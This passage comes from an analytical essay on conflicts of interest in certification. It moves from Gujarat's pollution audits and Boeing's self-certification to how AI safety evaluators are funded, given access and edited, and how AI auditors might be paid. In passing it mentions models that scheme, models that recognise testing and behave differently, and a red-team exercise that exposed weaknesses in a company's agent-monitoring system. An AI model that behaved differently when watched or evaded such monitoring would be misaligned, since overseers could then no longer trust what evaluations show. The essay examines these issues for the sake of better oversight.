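The strongest evidence that certifiers' incentives change their verdicts comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its air and water. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same factory and the regulator's power to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

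Nobody trusted the audit results. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half into the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

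- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half and as little as 35,000 for the worst quarter.

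Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors in the old system reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%, and random measurement errors would not cluster in that range.

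Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings at old-system factories within the limits, while auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this excess by 23.4 points, leaving

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points,

a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. It did not end them. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, against 14% in the repeat measurements.

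Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether honest error was the cause, because honest error would have been the same whoever paid. The firms evidently knew how to report high pollution and did so much less often when the factory was their client. The improvement was of similar size when the researchers compared these firms' readings with the repeat measurements, but it was less certain because they had far fewer readings.

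Factories in the new system also polluted less than the others. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits, mostly because they polluted water less. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator imposed its harshest penalties in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom when factories were slightly over it.

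### What the trial could not separate

The trial tested all four parts together, so it cannot show what payment alone did. A factory in the new system could no longer choose its auditor, set the fee or withhold payment. Its auditor also got more money and faced unannounced checks. Part of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to take the measurements, which would address low effort as much as the bending of results.

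The parts of the new system began at different times, which gives some clues about their separate effects. Reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Random assignment and central payment had already been in place for a year, so the bonus apparently removed some inaccuracy that remained under them. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and something else may have changed that season.

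Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their factories. The factories still chose and paid these auditors. If the finding is right, the prospect of being caught can improve an audit even when the payer stays the same.

But the parts probably depend on each other. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone, for three reasons. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or split it with the factory. Checks are less effective if factories can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

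The results may not carry over fully to ratings or aircraft. A second team can remeasure a factory's pollution within days and show that the first reading was wrong, but nobody can check a five-year forecast of mortgage losses that quickly. A judgement about how pilots will react is almost as hard to check. Gujarat's audits were also so unreliable that they had a lot of room to improve. The trial lasted only two years, which was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

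The trial persuaded Gujarat's regulator. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the trial, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors in 2012 and put the changes into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the reforms as only part of what the trial tested, so the trial's results don't guarantee that the adopted version works equally well.

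### Alternate weeks at Boeing

From 29 September 2025, Boeing's ODA unit and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over the previous eight months. It let Boeing issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both types from 20 July.

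Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two examiners, because the aircraft came from the same factories and any improvement in quality over the winter would have affected both examiners' results. The result supports the limited claim that Boeing's own inspectors can find about as much as the government's when both inspect finished aircraft. The South Carolina inspectors who had withstood pressure from managers are further evidence for this claim.

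The test was much less rigorous than the one in Gujarat. Everybody knew whether Boeing or the FAA would be inspecting in a given week. A manager with a doubtful aircraft could in principle have waited for one of Boeing's weeks, or taken extra care with aircraft due in one of the FAA's. Nothing public suggests that anyone did, but either would make the averages hard to interpret, because lenient inspectors can report as many faults as strict ones if they see worse aircraft. In Gujarat, a second team repeated some of the auditor's readings at the same factory, and the auditor did not know which ones it would repeat.

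Boeing also wanted its authority back, and the FAA would decide partly based on these weeks. That made lenient inspections unusually risky for the company, which had just received a proposed fine of more than $3 million over violations that included pressure on a unit member. Good results while the regulator is inspecting every other week for comparison are weaker evidence of what will happen once it stops.

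The FAA also published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many aircraft each side inspected, what counted as a finding, or how large a difference would still have been "comparable". The samples may have been too small for a useful comparison. If each side had inspected 170 aircraft, and the FAA had found a serious fault in 4% of them and Boeing in 2%, the FAA would have found about seven faulty aircraft and Boeing three or four. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, even if Boeing's inspectors really were missing half of the serious faults.

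The FAA also handed back the work to free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, which may matter more for safety than who signs the final certificate. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA was still issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself, so having a government inspector at the final stage had not prevented the failure. The FAA has since raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), so those inspectors now have more work to watch.

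The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, but the fault behind the two MAX crashes was in the design. Boeing and the FAA have not taken turns approving designs.

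## How AI evaluators are paid, chosen and given access

AI developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, and no regulator takes turns testing them. American developers can release a model without anyone else's approval. A bad verdict from an outside evaluator may embarrass them but doesn't stop the sale, so the evaluator has less power than a rating agency or a Boeing unit member. Developers therefore have less reason to press for a good verdict, and they can easily do without one. Whether or not they pay outside evaluators, developers decide who may test an unreleased model, for how long, and often what the testers may publish.

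### Who pays outside evaluators

Since GPT-4, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has let outside groups use their own methods to test early versions of its models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private groups including METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo have opposite policies on money.

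METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models for free. It could buy tokens for a model already on sale, but it can't buy access to an unreleased one unless the developer agrees.

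Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, generally charges the organisations it works for a market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both fees that depend on the result and any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Apollo also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. The rule on fees is stricter than the rating agencies' practice, since an agency normally earned its full fee only if the arranger used the rating. However, an evaluator paid a flat fee still has a reason to want another contract. Even fewer companies build the most advanced AI models than arranged most subprime deals, so each client matters a great deal.

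The consulting firm Accenture has closer commercial ties to the company it evaluates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired Accenture in September 2026. Stanciuc (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

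Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the managers of Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, may depend on it much more. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Like the Indian rating agencies that also sold consulting, Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with its client, though nobody has shown that this affects its evaluations.

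Evaluators funded by donations can also have ties to developers. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn has also called for a pause in developing more powerful AI, so it is hard to guess whether such a donor would want a verdict to favor developers.

METR's staff have personal ties to developers as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify auditors with such ties. The criticism is fair because friendship can make an evaluator lenient as easily as a fee can. But the field is small, and an evaluator with no friends at the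 leading developers might also lack the expertise to examine them. Defenders of the FAA's delegation make the same argument about aircraft engineers.

### Access that a developer can refuse

An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can no longer do much of the work its donors fund. The threat of losing access could therefore influence METR much as the threat of losing fees influenced rating agencies.

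Government evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute in September 2026. British taxpayers fund the institute, so Anthropic doesn't control its examiners' pay, but it could still decide whether they examined the model. By contrast, a manufacturer that refuses the FAA access doesn't get its aircraft certified. The refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic expected a bad result, since it may have had other reasons, such as its release schedule.

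Developers can also grant access but allow too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. An honest evaluator with a few days would have missed them, whoever paid for the evaluation. To outsiders, the evaluator would seem to have made little effort, although the developer had set the time limit.

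### Assessors who work inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, however much time the evaluator has. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it.

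Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside a company with access close to an employee's. But the 737 MAX case supports its reasoning. An outsider who could read Boeing's internal documents and talk to the designers might have learned of the change to MCAS that the FAA's certification engineers did not know about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit embedded assessors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees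 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman promised.

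Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has an unusual conflict of interest among the four assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has been an investor in Goodfire since 2025 and so partly owns a company that assesses OpenAI. If this influenced Goodfire at all, it might make its verdicts too harsh, much as a rating agency might rate a bond too low to please a client who profits when the bond falls.

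| | Who pays the evaluator | Who selects it | Who grants and can withdraw access | Who can edit or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which gives it narrower publication rights than METR |
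| METR and Apollo at OpenAI | Donors for METR; normally the client for Apollo | OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Before 2004, Boeing paid its designees but the FAA appointed them. METR's position at Anthropic is almost the reverse, because METR pays its own assessors but Anthropic invited them in. Unlike Boeing's managers, Anthropic can't cut an assessor's salary or write their performance review. An assessor might still hope to work for Anthropic one day, since AI developers pay far more than most nonprofits.

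Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot lawfully remove its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has some protection because ending the arrangement would be embarrassing after such a public promise. But Anthropic could grant less access next time, or answer questions more slowly, and outsiders would probably never notice.

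### Who edits the reports

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded assessors could take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

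These fears are reasonable, especially when METR works with both companies. But an employee who watches an assessor to protect secrets could discourage colleagues from speaking freely. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

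METR's reports show how the terms have varied. Between February and March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't censor the finished draft, but weaker evidence about whether the veto influenced the writing, because reviewers who know a client can block publication may choose milder words from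 the start.

Anthropic made much more use of its rights in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding this information may well serve safety if faster AI research is dangerous, but it would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers cannot tell which reason mattered more for a particular passage.

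METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than what investors in mortgage securities got, since they didn't know which agencies an issuer had asked and rejected. Readers who know about a redaction can trust the conclusion less, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

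Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for the public to rely on opaque judgements. Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against settled rules, evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might undermine human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one, so redactions could slow the science as well as hide problems.

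### METR's criticism of Anthropic

No published study has measured whether funding from developers changes the results of AI evaluations, and the available evidence consists of individual cases. Such a study would be difficult because there are few evaluators, and they have examined few models. The catastrophes whose risk they try to assess have also not happened, so researchers cannot compare evaluations with outcomes as they compared credit ratings with defaults.

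METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company that controls its access. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences.

METR also criticised the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

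The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

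Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than two, but the difference is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its separate November assessment, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A reader of the August report would not have learned how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of two. METR learned this because it could read both versions, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators deep access.

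Anthropic also gave METR more access in October, five months after the critical review in May, so the criticism evidently hadn't ended the relationship. That is encouraging, but it is only one evaluator and one developer, at a time when Anthropic was publicly promoting independent scrutiny. If a company quietly stopped inviting an evaluator, there would be no such record. METR also concluded, alongside its criticisms, that the current risk was low, and nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if METR told it to stop using a model.

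### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

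The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information the company had good reason to protect, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish an inconvenient employee. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell METR. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Boeing similarly made it harder for unit members to pass on concerns by limiting their contact with the FAA.

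The dispute did not end METR's work with OpenAI. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR was also one of the four assessors that signed agreements in November. But a developer has good reason to want to know about weaknesses in its security, so the October exercise is a weak test of whether OpenAI tolerates unwelcome findings.

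### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Developers can also shop for good results, as bond issuers did. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote for the better of two answers, each from a different unnamed model, and the operator turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

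The best of 27 scores may be high because that version is the best, in which case choosing it is ordinary product development, or because it received favorable votes by chance. Singh and colleagues tested how much chance could matter by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received scores 17 points apart. A developer could have published the higher score without improving the model.

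A bond issuer who shops for ratings still sells the bond that the agency rated, but Meta advertised the score of one version of its model and released another. The advertised version, an experimental one tuned for conversation, had reached second place, while the version released to the public later ranked 32nd.

Large developers also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on the kind of questions Arena users ask.

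The operator replied that it had announced its policy on unreleased models in 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also argued that new votes after release correct a lucky score. That is a good answer to the problem of luck if the listed model is the one the developer released, but it doesn't address the advantage from training data. The operator also disputed some of the study's figures and noted that the training experiment had used a different test from the Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

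The Arena began as a university research project and is now a business. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and began selling evaluations that September, with AI developers among its potential customers. It raised another $150 million in January 2026, when its sales were running at about $30 million a year. Its move to selling evaluations resembles the rating agencies' move to charging issuers in the 1970s. Users' votes still determine the scores, so the Arena has less room to favour a customer than a rating committee does, but it decides how often each model appears, which versions to list and which votes to discard. A study could compare customers' scores with other developers' scores before and after September 2025, using a second leaderboard as the benchmark.

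### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Readers can take a conflict of interest into account only if they know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models.

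OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Some of them had not known they were helping to build a test for OpenAI.

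Epoch AI now publishes its donors in *Funders*, which lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including about $26 million in 2026 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. But a list of donations may not include a company's payment for a particular benchmark, so Epoch would still need to disclose such a payment alongside the results.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and reported a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced in December. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch said OpenAI might also have used more computing power, a more capable setup or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But an evaluator anxious to please its funder could have withheld the lower score.

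## Proposals for paying and choosing AI auditors

Whether an AI evaluator publishes an unwelcome result today depends on its own integrity and the developer's tolerance. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to make auditors less dependent on the developers they examine. The table shows who would choose and pay the auditor under each proposal, and which cause of error the proposal mainly addresses.

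| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors | The developer, from those the government licenses | Normally the developer | Some bending and low effort |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer, which assesses the risk | The developer, through its premium | Bending and low effort, for losses the insurer can pay |
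| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Selection, and bending towards one client |
| Industry standards body | Nobody, since one body tests every model | The industry | Selection |
| Rules on conduct | The developer | The developer | The most direct rewards for bending |

### Auditors whom the government licenses and the developer hires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies the government licenses to audit them. It covers developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It was referred to two House committees that day, the last action listed in LegiScan's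 *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The developer must "retain" a licensed IVO, so the developer chooses which one. The bill does not specify who pays, though a company that retains an auditor normally does. The bill also has no rule on when a developer may replace its IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences and write rules on conflicts of interest, which might fill these gaps.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs would have a financial incentive at odds with high safety standards if developers chose and paid them. This is also the main objection to issuer-pays ratings. The nonprofit Fathom, which has promoted the IVO model for two years, thinks licensing can address this problem. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire auditors that have no government licence and so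 lack the protections for financial independence that come with one. Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious commercial reason to favour developers.

The history of ratings and aircraft approvals gives little support to licensing on its own. The SEC had officially recognised the agencies that issued the 2006 mortgage ratings, and the FAA had authorised Boeing's unit. Boeing's own employees made many of the findings on the 737 MAX, yet a commentary in Fortune (2026) offers the company as a good example, on the grounds that it would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem could fly.

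The FRONTIER Act does add several protections that issuer-paid credit ratings lacked. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad verdict the way a bond issuer could by declining to publish a rating. Each IVO must also submit its methods to the government for approval, and can lose its licence for departing from them significantly. Moody's could not have quietly loosened its Aaa limit under such a rule. The government could also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. However, the bill doesn't require these checks to be random or regular.

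The IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows them. The 737 MAX shows why checking adequacy matters, since its approval largely followed the established process. The bill also gives IVOs a right of access to internal records, systems and staff, and requires them to report any material limits on that access. This would help prevent errors caused by missing evidence, provided the IVO knew what to ask for.

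How much the threat of losing a licence deters an IVO depends on how many clients it has. Suppose it has n equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave unless it gets a lenient verdict. If the IVO refuses, it keeps n − 1 clients. If it bends, it keeps all n unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, which happens with probability q. Leaving conscience aside, it gains by bending if

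n × (1 − q) > n − 1, which means q < 1/n.

A 20% chance of losing its licence is enough to deter an IVO with five clients, but an IVO with one client is deterred only if the loss is certain, because refusing costs it as much as getting caught. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Many IVOs might therefore have just one or two of these clients and be hard to deter, unless they also do other work that depends on their reputation.

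Selection remains a problem too. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and methods, so a developer could compare the licensed IVOs and hire the one whose methods suit its models best. The bill does not require the developer to name the IVOs it approached and rejected. Even if every IVO were honest, choosing among them this way would bias the verdicts in developers' favour, as rating shopping inflates credit ratings.

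The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Rating agencies had similar protection. There is a reasonable case for the shield, since a small audit firm could not pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work without protection. But it leaves the loss of the IVO's licence as the main penalty for carelessness, and that threat may be weakest for the firms most dependent on one developer.

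### State laws, and what a certificate is worth

California has already enacted a looser version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs, and it does not require developers to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

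An earlier version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for getting certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. The final law drops this presumption, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

Dropping the presumption makes certificates less useful to developers but probably makes auditors more honest. A certificate that protects a company in court would create demand for favourable verdicts whether or not anyone believed them, as capital rules did for AAA ratings. Without that protection, though, a developer that expects a bad verdict can avoid the audit.

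Connecticut kept some of the legal reward for certification, which would help a company in court without fully shielding it, according to the AI Frontiers essay. The state's pilot programme begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. The consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, and a separate body must evaluate the programme, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill. The pilot could provide useful evidence if the evaluation compares the certificates with an independent assessment of the same products, rather than relying only on the companies' opinions of the programme.

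Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers over catastrophic risks, so if it passed, federal rules on who chooses the auditor would largely replace state ones.

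### Insurers who lose money if they are wrong

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, whereas an auditor that does so keeps its fee. Insurers might even pay for precautions that their customers neglect. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbouring houses, and that added protection benefits the insurer but not the homeowner.

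For insurers to work as auditors, courts must hold developers liable for the harm their models cause, and developers must be unable to operate without insurance. The insurer also needs enough access and expertise to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and enough capital to pay claims. If these conditions hold, the insurer has a strong reason to assess developers thoroughly and to resist pressure from them.

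The capital requirement is the hardest to meet. If an insurer can pay at most K, its expected loss is

Σ p(L) × min(L, K),

where p(L) is the probability of a loss of size L. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year and the insurer $5 million. If it cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

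The public would bear any loss above K, much as the holder of a senior tranche bears losses the junior tranches cannot absorb. Insurance would therefore work best for smaller disasters. The FRONTIER Act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, and a large insurer could cover some such incidents.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee, priced by risk, for each large training run. A government can pay larger claims than a private insurer. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used, and if nothing else affected the price, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount. Government officials also lose no money personally if they set the fee too low, so public insurance weakens the incentive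 to price risk accurately that made private insurance attractive.

Private insurers also have trouble assessing the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot tell which models their customers use, how customers govern them, or whether the safeguards customers claim to have exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. AIG and other insurers have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer covering a frontier developer could demand much deeper access before issuing a policy, but it would have even fewer past losses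 to learn from.

Financial exposure is a good way to discourage auditors from bending their findings, but AIG's experience in 2008 shows that it doesn't always correct mistaken beliefs. AIG had money at stake and still shared the rating agencies' mistaken belief about house prices.

Developers could also shop around for insurance. If three honest insurers estimate the same risk and the developer takes the cheapest quote, it will tend to choose the insurer that has underestimated the danger most. As in the earlier calculation for ratings, the lowest of three unbiased estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. Experienced insurers add a margin to correct for this, which is an advantage over a rating agency that loses nothing from being too generous. But insurers would struggle to choose the right margin for a risk nobody has measured well.

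Another way to raise more capital is to sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers with weaker safety practices should pay these investors a higher rate. An independent index, which the essay compares to a credit rating, would measure those practices. The bonds would supply money for losses, but somebody would still have to pay for the index and choose who compiles it.

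### Pooled money and assigned auditors

A simpler way to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors is to have someone else choose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Developers would contribute a share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would have to meet set standards and would switch to assessing a different company after a fixed period.

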